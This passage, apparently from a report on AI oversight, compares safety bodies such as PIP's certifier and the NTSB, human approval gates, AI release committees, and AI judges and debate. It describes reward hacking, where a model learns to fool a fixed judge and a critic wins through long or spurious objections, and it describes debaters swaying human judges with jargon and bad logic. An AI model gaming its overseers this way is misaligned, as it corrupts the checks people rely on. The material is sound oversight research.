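The closest of these cases to a client-pays audit involved a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants.

European law required the French breast implant maker PIP to have a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. Similar bodies will assess some high-risk AI systems. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which checked PIP's paperwork and quality procedures. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP's employees could hide the industrial gel and prepare false records. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons had reported an unusual number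 of implant ruptures.

PIP's payments to TÜV may not explain why TÜV missed the fraud. PIP deceived TÜV, and a certifier paid by the state might have missed the same fraud if it had also announced its visits and tested no implants. French judges ruled in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent, but they did not rule that it had protected a client. The payments may still have contributed indirectly, because a firm competing for clients has little reason to offer intrusive checks that the law doesn't require.

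In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. Checking PIP's purchase records might have revealed that the company was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

The EU has since required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay these bodies. The visits should make crude fraud harder to hide, but one guaranteed surprise visit in five years is a much weaker deterrent than the back-checks in Gujarat, which covered a fifth of auditors' readings. Unlike the back-checks, the visits test the manufacturer rather than the auditor.

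### Taking the accident investigator out of the transport department

When Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967, it put the board inside the Department of Transportation, which also housed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB investigates accidents and often finds fault with the FAA's rules or inspections. The department supplied the board's money and administrative support, so it had some control over a body that might criticise it.

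A 1974 law made the NTSB a separate agency, on the grounds that no agency could properly investigate a department it belonged to. The president appoints its five members for fixed terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may come from the same party. The NTSB has a strong reputation for candour, and people who want an independent investigator for AI accidents often cite it as a model.

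Separation from the department gave the NTSB no power to enforce its advice. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door lock and the cabin floor. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the problem through voluntary modifications, and an earlier separation would not have changed that decision. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

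That case also makes the reform's success less clear, because the NTSB gave its blunt and correct advice while it still belonged to the department. Its members and investigators may have valued accuracy enough to resist pressure, or the department may have applied very little. Flying has become far safer since 1974, but better engines, radar, training and cockpit warnings all contributed, so the accident rate doesn't measure what independence achieved.

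The NTSB still depends on manufacturers and airlines for information. It invites them to join its investigations because they know their own equipment best. It keeps them out of the final analysis of the cause, but that analysis rests on facts they helped to gather. An investigator of AI accidents would probably need similar help from the developer. NTSB members' appointments are also less secure than their fixed terms suggest. In May 2025 the White House dismissed a member before his term had ended.

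### Reading the record of failures

Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so they are poor evidence of how often dependent safety bodies fail. Suppose that 180 of 200 safety bodies depend on the organisations they check, and that 5 percent of the dependent bodies and 5 percent of the independent ones fail to prevent a disaster. Nine of the ten resulting inquiries would examine a dependent body, even though dependence had made no difference. The shuttle flew 87 times between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents without losing a crew, and its safety staff depended on the programme throughout.

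The examples of success are just as selective, because the *Columbia* board chose its three models for their good records and did not look for independent bodies that had failed.

Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The *Columbia* board consulted an expert on hindsight bias and tried to reconstruct what engineers knew before each launch. Foam had come off on many flights, perhaps all of them, and the shuttles had returned. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette. The board pointed out that this description was possible only in hindsight, and the managers didn't think they were gambling with the crew's lives.

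Disasters have many causes, and an inquiry's remit affects which ones it emphasises. Warwick reported that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s. An independent safety office might therefore also have been short of staff. International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) describes Fukushima as a national crisis and not just an accident, and points to the same weaknesses in Japan's handling of COVID-19. If this is right, moving the regulator out of the economy ministry addressed only part of the problem.

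Warnings given before an accident are less affected by hindsight than findings made afterwards. Congress's auditors criticised the funding of NASA's safety staff in 1990, and Boeing's representatives reported pressure in 2016, both before the disasters that followed. Similar warnings must exist at organisations that never had a disaster. Comparing the two groups would show much better how dangerous dependence is, but few organisations publish such warnings until an accident forces them to.

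## Human reviewers at approval gates

At an approval gate, a doctor may sign a prescription that an AI has chosen, or a programmer may let an agent run a command it has written. The reviewer is a check only if they stop some bad outputs that would otherwise go ahead, and one who approves everything only gives others someone to blame.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careful. Someone who approves 97 percent of outputs may be checking a good system carefully or a poor one carelessly. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many outputs were wrong and how many of those the reviewer stopped.

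### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the draft law called for competent overseers with authority to intervene but gave little guidance on what would make their oversight effective.

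Laux argues that overseers fail either because they lack the competence to spot errors or because they have the wrong incentives. A reviewer may be bored or short of time, and an outside auditor may want to be hired again. He proposes designing the job on the assumption that the overseer may fail. He takes this idea, institutionalised distrust, from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because elections, fixed terms and courts guard against bad officials.

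Laux derives six principles for human oversight of AI from the idea of institutionalised distrust. Whoever introduces human oversight should justify it, ideally with tests showing that it works. Overseers should serve for limited periods, although replacing them loses expertise, and more than one person should decide. The other three principles are limits on each institution's powers, ways for people to challenge decisions and hold overseers to account, and transparency. Laux wrote them mainly for public bodies, but thinks they may also be useful in companies.

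Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. A requirement for human review then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the reviewer. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop, which would make an ineffective reviewer worse than none. Still, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as American policymakers' default safeguard.

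Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that people can oversee it. Laux largely agrees, but points out that tests need a benchmark. Researchers can count the injuries a reviewer prevents, but people disagree about what counts as a fair decision on a loan or a welfare claim. Green's objection seems strongest for decisions like these, where a reviewer has no fact to check the output against.

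The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on the developer doesn't adequately address how the system's design and the setting where it's used cause the bias. An employer who gives a reviewer hundreds of cases a day can cancel the effect of a warning in the manual.

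### People who knew the machine could be wrong

Knowing that an automated aid can be wrong may not help reviewers much. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

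The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without one. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

These students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. A duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may therefore change what they say about the machine more than how much they rely on it.

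The aid also improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. A company that measured only the average would conclude that people and machine worked well together. It would miss that people had become much worse at the job of an approval gate, which is to catch the machine's failures.

A second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but two people who both trust the system may make the same mistake. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs made as many of these errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing events the aid had missed.

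People's accuracy seems to depend on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar simulation and told students which part of their performance they would have to justify afterwards. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Students who expected to justify their speed, or how well they tracked a moving target, showed no such improvement. An employer who judges reviewers by how many cases they clear is therefore holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

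Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that holding professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots risk their licences and their lives on every real flight, so having to justify themselves to an experimenter may have added little pressure. Someone approving an AI's output usually has much less to lose.

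### More code than people can read

The people who approve the most AI actions are probably programmers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure isn't proof of carelessness, but users do see many acceptable requests between the few they should refuse.

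Rare faults are hard to spot, even for people looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing code is a different task, but reviewers face the same difficulty as an AI system improves, because they see fewer true faults.

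Many users respond by turning off the approval step. In an earlier study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a better use of their attention, provided the agent does nothing irreversible before they notice.

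The best measurements of review load come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the code changes merged per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly met the goal, and AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer had doubled.

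| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. Nearly all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

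This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the comments that disappeared had rarely caught anything serious. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. People hadn't stopped paying attention altogether, since AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size.

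The company's target may have made things worse. It counted merged changes, including any with missed defects, so refusing a change held the count down. The reviewers were developers working under the same target. He and colleagues didn't test whether this made reviewers more lenient, and volume alone could explain the whole shift.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* relays a similar finding from another company, which sells tools in this market: the number of changes merged with no review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani notes the company's commercial interest but finds the figure hard to dismiss because nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

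Extra time would solve only part of the problem. Manheim and Homewood point out that even a complex system's own developers often don't understand the effects of a change to its code. A second look can catch what a tired reviewer overlooked, but not a kind of fault the reviewer doesn't know how to recognise. Reviewers may also get worse over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skills they need for oversight by doing the work themselves, and that AI now does much of that work for them.

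### How Utah loosens a gate

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors review the AI's decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample.

The doctor is an approval gate only for the first 100 patients. After that, a patient may already be using the wrong drug when a doctor reviews the case, so the review can improve the system but can't stop that prescription. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made this complaint about an earlier Utah pilot, warning that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

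There is a reasonable case for loosening this gate. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild, and checking every prescription forever would remove much of the benefit. But 100 patients are too few to reveal uncommon errors. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, there would be a 61 percent chance of finding none among the first 100 patients and an 8 percent chance of finding none among the first 500, assuming the doctors recognise every harmful prescription they see.

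Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, instead describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10 percent. During the sampling stage, a doctor would have about a one in ten chance of seeing any given dangerous renewal.

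Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed each renewal the first didn't approve. In 97 percent of cases at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate, so the second doctors accepted about two thirds of the renewals the first had held back.

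According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had declined to approve. That arrangement can identify a doctor who refuses too much, but not one who approves too much. To measure both, the pilot would also need to send some approved renewals to a second doctor who didn't know the first one's answer.

Who runs the review also matters. The contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company, Nolla, "fully responsible" for monitoring its own activities. Nolla must send data to the state, and state-vetted auditors may examine it. The contract also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives the company its own reason to want errors found.

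The prices in these pilots pay for little of a doctor's time. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which would cover 96 seconds of review by a doctor who costs $150 an hour, before any other expense. A company charging this little probably loses money on every case that a doctor checks properly, and starts to make money once doctors check only a sample. It therefore has a strong interest in reaching that stage, and if it also employs the reviewing doctors, they have a reason not to block the move.

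The state's medical advisers had no part in designing the Doctronic gate. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it, said that financial motives had overridden patient safety, and called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

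Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. TechTarget quotes a letter stating that Doctronic's AI may not start new prescriptions. Within the year, Utah had allowed another company's AI to start them, though for a much milder condition. The state negotiated a separate agreement for that AI, so this isn't quite the scope creep Mello described, but the first pilot may have made the second easier to accept.

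### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

Rewarding reviewers for being right fails to motivate careful review when faults are rare. Suppose that one output in 100 is faulty, and that a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the sound outputs. Over 10,000 cases, this reviewer stops 80 faults, misses 20 and refuses 198 sound outputs. That makes 97.8 percent of the decisions correct, compared with 99 percent for a reviewer who approves everything unread.

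A reviewer must therefore get credit for a refusal only when someone else later confirms the fault. The reviewer shouldn't confirm it, because they would gain from a false alarm, and neither should the manager whose product is waiting.

Confirmed faults accumulate too slowly to show who is reviewing well. In this example, a reviewer would see only 20 faults in 2,000 cases, and nobody would know about the ones they missed. Planting faults, already suggested as a test for auditors, would work for reviewers too. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto scans of real luggage. If reviewers must catch at least 14 of 20 planted faults to pass, one who catches 80 percent of faults on average passes about 91 percent of the time, and one who catches half passes about 6 percent of the time. Planting also makes faults less rare, which should help reviewers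 stay alert.

Reviewers also need enough time. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to a summary in the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). A company can cap the number of cases per reviewer and let work wait when the queue is full. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

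A refusal must also be hard to bypass by asking another reviewer. Suppose a product manager can take a refused output to a second reviewer and needs only one approval. If each reviewer independently catches 80 percent of faults, a faulty output gets through 36 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. An appeal should go to someone who sees the first reviewer's reasons and has to answer them in writing.

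Refusing approval shouldn't damage a reviewer's career, as it could for Boeing's authorised representatives. A company could have someone outside the product team appraise the people who approve AI outputs, as NASA does for its technical authorities. It could also publish how often reviewers who refused something later lost their posts.

If each review in the example takes two minutes of someone paid $60 an hour, and each wrongful refusal costs $20 in delay, careful review of 10,000 outputs costs about $24,000. It stops 80 faults, so it is worthwhile if a fault that gets through does more than about $300 of damage on average. An agent's faulty edit to a draft document probably does less damage than that, but wrongly deleting customer records would do far more. Requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm would let reviewers spend much longer on each one.

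Refusals can also cause harm. Laux describes algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people prefer a human's prediction even after seeing that an algorithm is more accurate. Some aircraft makers let the flight system override the pilot for this reason. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to direct overseers not to intervene when doing so would increase the risk. A patient whose doctor wrongly refuses to renew a necessary drug may be worse off than if the AI had decided alone. Rewards for justified refusals therefore need to be paired with penalties for unjustified ones.

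### Release committees inside AI companies

People who decide whether to release a new model have weeks to read the evidence and have expert staff to explain it. Time pressure and boredom therefore affect their decisions less than who appointed them and who can overrule them.

At Anthropic, safety staff who criticise a draft Risk Report can only advise, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer is the closest to a separate reviewer, but requiring a second approval protects against a bad release only if the officer can withhold that approval without risking their job.

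OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company's leadership appointed the group's members. The April 2025 version leaves the decision to release a model with the chief executive or someone they choose. Like NASA's safety chief in 2006, the group can object to a launch but cannot stop it.

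OpenAI also has a stronger gate above management. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI, can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allow it, under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when the company restructured in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the board of the for-profit company. The committee therefore has much more formal independence than the staff group. But its members work part-time and, like *Columbia*'s managers, can act only on the concerns that reach them from employees.

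A committee also needs to meet before the company commits to a launch date. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. Even so, anyone who wanted more tests would have had to argue against a launch the company had already planned to celebrate.

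Planted cases could work here as well. A board could have an outside expert remove a key result from a copy of an old risk report, or add an unsupported claim, and see whether the committee noticed. Releases are too infrequent for statistics, but the board would still learn something useful if the committee passed a report with an obvious flaw. The board could also ask for a list of every release the committee had delayed or changed, with the reasons. An empty list might mean that staff fix problems before the committee meets, and interviewing them would help the board check this.

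Wrongly refusing to release a model can do much more harm than wrongly refusing a prescription. A delay of several months could cost a leading developer billions of dollars in sales and give the market to a competitor with weaker safeguards. This is a good reason to let someone overrule a release committee, but a weaker reason to give that power to the chief executive, whose own targets depend on the launch. A board committee that had to publish its reasons could weigh the same harms with less to gain from the decision.

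## AI models that check other AI models

People can't read everything that AI systems now produce, so companies have other models read it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools came to review most code changes while human review fell. A reviewing model doesn't get bored and has no client to lose, but it may miss the same errors as the model it checks.

### Separate rewards for a model

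A model's fitness function consists of the reward it gets in training and its developer's decision to keep using it. Keeping an overseer's fitness function separate from that of the model it checks means training the overseer on different data and for a different reward, which should not rise when the checked model succeeds. Ideally, a different developer should build the overseer.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks, then makes a monitor by giving a copy of the agent new instructions. The copy isn't rewarded for approving the agent's work, but it may still mistake a shortcut that was rewarded in the agent's training for good work. The developer could retrain the copy and reward it for correct alarms, but the two models would still have the same origin. If the developer then tried five monitors and kept the one that interrupted work least, it would be selecting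 for leniency, as a client might when choosing an audit firm.

The checked model can also adapt to its overseer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model, which stayed fixed, as the reward. As training continued, the model learned what the judge would accept, and the verdicts became more favourable while the answers became less accurate.

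### Judges that favour familiar answers

Models tend to rate their own answers highly, but this could be because the answers are good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, controlled for this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

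Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding names would not eliminate it. The bias also persisted when judges ranked the answers without a list of criteria. It was about half as large for simulated conversations with patients. Some of the bias may reflect agreement with an answer's content, since a model that rates a certain drug as best will both recommend that drug and rank the recommendation highly. That is still a problem for oversight, because a model that makes a mistake for this reason is poorly suited to catch it.

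Using a different model from the same family as the judge removes only part of the problem. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no judge saw its own answers, yet judges from four families of openly available models all favoured answers from their own family. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. A simpler measure, which compared how each judge treated its own family and other families, made Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's almost neutral, but most of that difference came from Qwen's answers being better.

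Familiarity seems to explain much of this bias. Judges could more easily predict text from their own model family, and controlling for this shrank the family effect by 61 percent. The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the two answers changed which one won in 55 percent of comparisons.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the bias extends to unrelated models that make similar mistakes. Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models and gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

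### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that they work in similar ways, because accurate models agree on most questions. If two models make errors independently and each answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, they will agree 82 percent of the time. Researchers therefore compare the models' errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would probably agree more than 33 percent of the time. But pairs from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, as did pairs of more accurate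 models. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group.

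The cost of shared mistakes follows from a short formula. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults (*m* = 0.1) and their misses are independent, they both miss 1 percent of faults. If their misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5 percent. The second reviewer catches a share (1 − ρ)(1 − *m*) of the faults that the first one misses, so this correlation reduces that share from 90 percent to 45 percent.

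In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana use a more general version of this formula that allows for reviewers with different error rates. They tested 15 openly available models from five families on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict either from its written answer or with a probe, a simple classifier that works from the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. The table applies these correlations to two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults.

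| Correlation between misses | Faults both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% | 0% |

In practice, the gain from mixing families was smaller and less reliable. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9 percent of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 percent when they came from the same family. With another type of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, mostly because some models were much more accurate than others. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

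The formula also shows how a second checker can become less useful as models improve. Suppose each model's miss rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Oversight improves, because the share of faults that both models miss falls from 4.6 to 1.4 percent. But the second model catches only 29 percent of what the first one misses, down from 54 percent.

### Nine judges with two votes

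Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts *k* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, so a person who stops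 checking once the models agree would miss those errors.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On ambiguous sentences, the models may have shared a reasonable convention that most people didn't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors, both across vendors and between two different kinds of AI judge. The possible causes it lists include similar training, unstated conventions and overly literal reading, but its data can't separate them. Still, human panels did better on Kohli's measure, at four to six effective votes, so the models' judgements do seem unusually alike.

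Other experiments also found little gain from larger panels. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels scored 89.61 percent, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent when they all had the same instructions. A company that wants a second opinion may therefore need to vary the method as well as the model, for example by having one model read the code and another run it.

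Sometimes a developer can detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test can't detect models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A model trained to be consistent could therefore pass while making just as many mistakes.

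### Rewarding models for opposing each other

Developers can also give two models opposite rewards, so that each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game along these lines, similar in spirit to paying advocates for opposite decisions:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
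4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose one model gives a false total for the number of primes below a million. Its opponent asks for a total for each half of the range and points to a half where the total is wrong. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. In theory, ideal debaters could use this method to settle questions far too large for the judge to work through, including some whose answers the judge could not check directly.

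The original theory of debate assumed that an honest debater could carry out impractically long computations. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent that uses far more.

In the first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and a judge of ordinary arguments doesn't have that protection.

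In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models that had read a story argued over a question about it before judges who couldn't see the story. A tool marked which of the models' quotations were genuine. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 percent and of human judges from 60 to 88 percent. With a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, model judges reached only 54 percent and human judges 78 percent.

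These gains came largely from giving the judge missing information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when the judge and debaters had the same information, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate did beat a single adviser on every task. The experiments on forensic experts and company valuations suggested that human opponents, too, are more useful for finding evidence than for weighing it.

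### When debate helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges that could see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with judges that heard only from the proposer.

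In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judge also checked the work less often once a critic had commented, much as people do with an automated aid. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent criticism may provide most of the benefit at lower cost.

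Results differ between human and model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser did not improve it. With only two answers to choose from, 58 percent is not far above guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

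Debaters can also manipulate human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Some debaters used extra length, jargon, bad logic or an early framing of the case. These tactics moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The experiment used debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller.

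Whether truth has an advantage in debate seems to depend on the evidence available. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters helped judges reach the right answer, but their judges could rely on verified quotations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. Debate could also be weaker when both debaters hold the same false view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, so the debater assigned to defend the truth may do it badly.

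*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having two models cooperate to resolve their disagreements gave better results than debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Cooperation may be the better method when neither model gains from a wrong answer, but it offers less protection when one of them does, which is the case adversarial oversight is meant for.

The best evidence that opposed rewards change behaviour comes from training. In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 percent. Separate rewards helped even though the same model played both solver and critic.

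The critic also needed limits. With no word limit, it won almost every time by writing long criticisms that convinced the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a 150-word limit, which also prevented more detailed explanations. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. A critic rewarded only for winning has an incentive to raise false alarms, as does an inspector paid for each violation.

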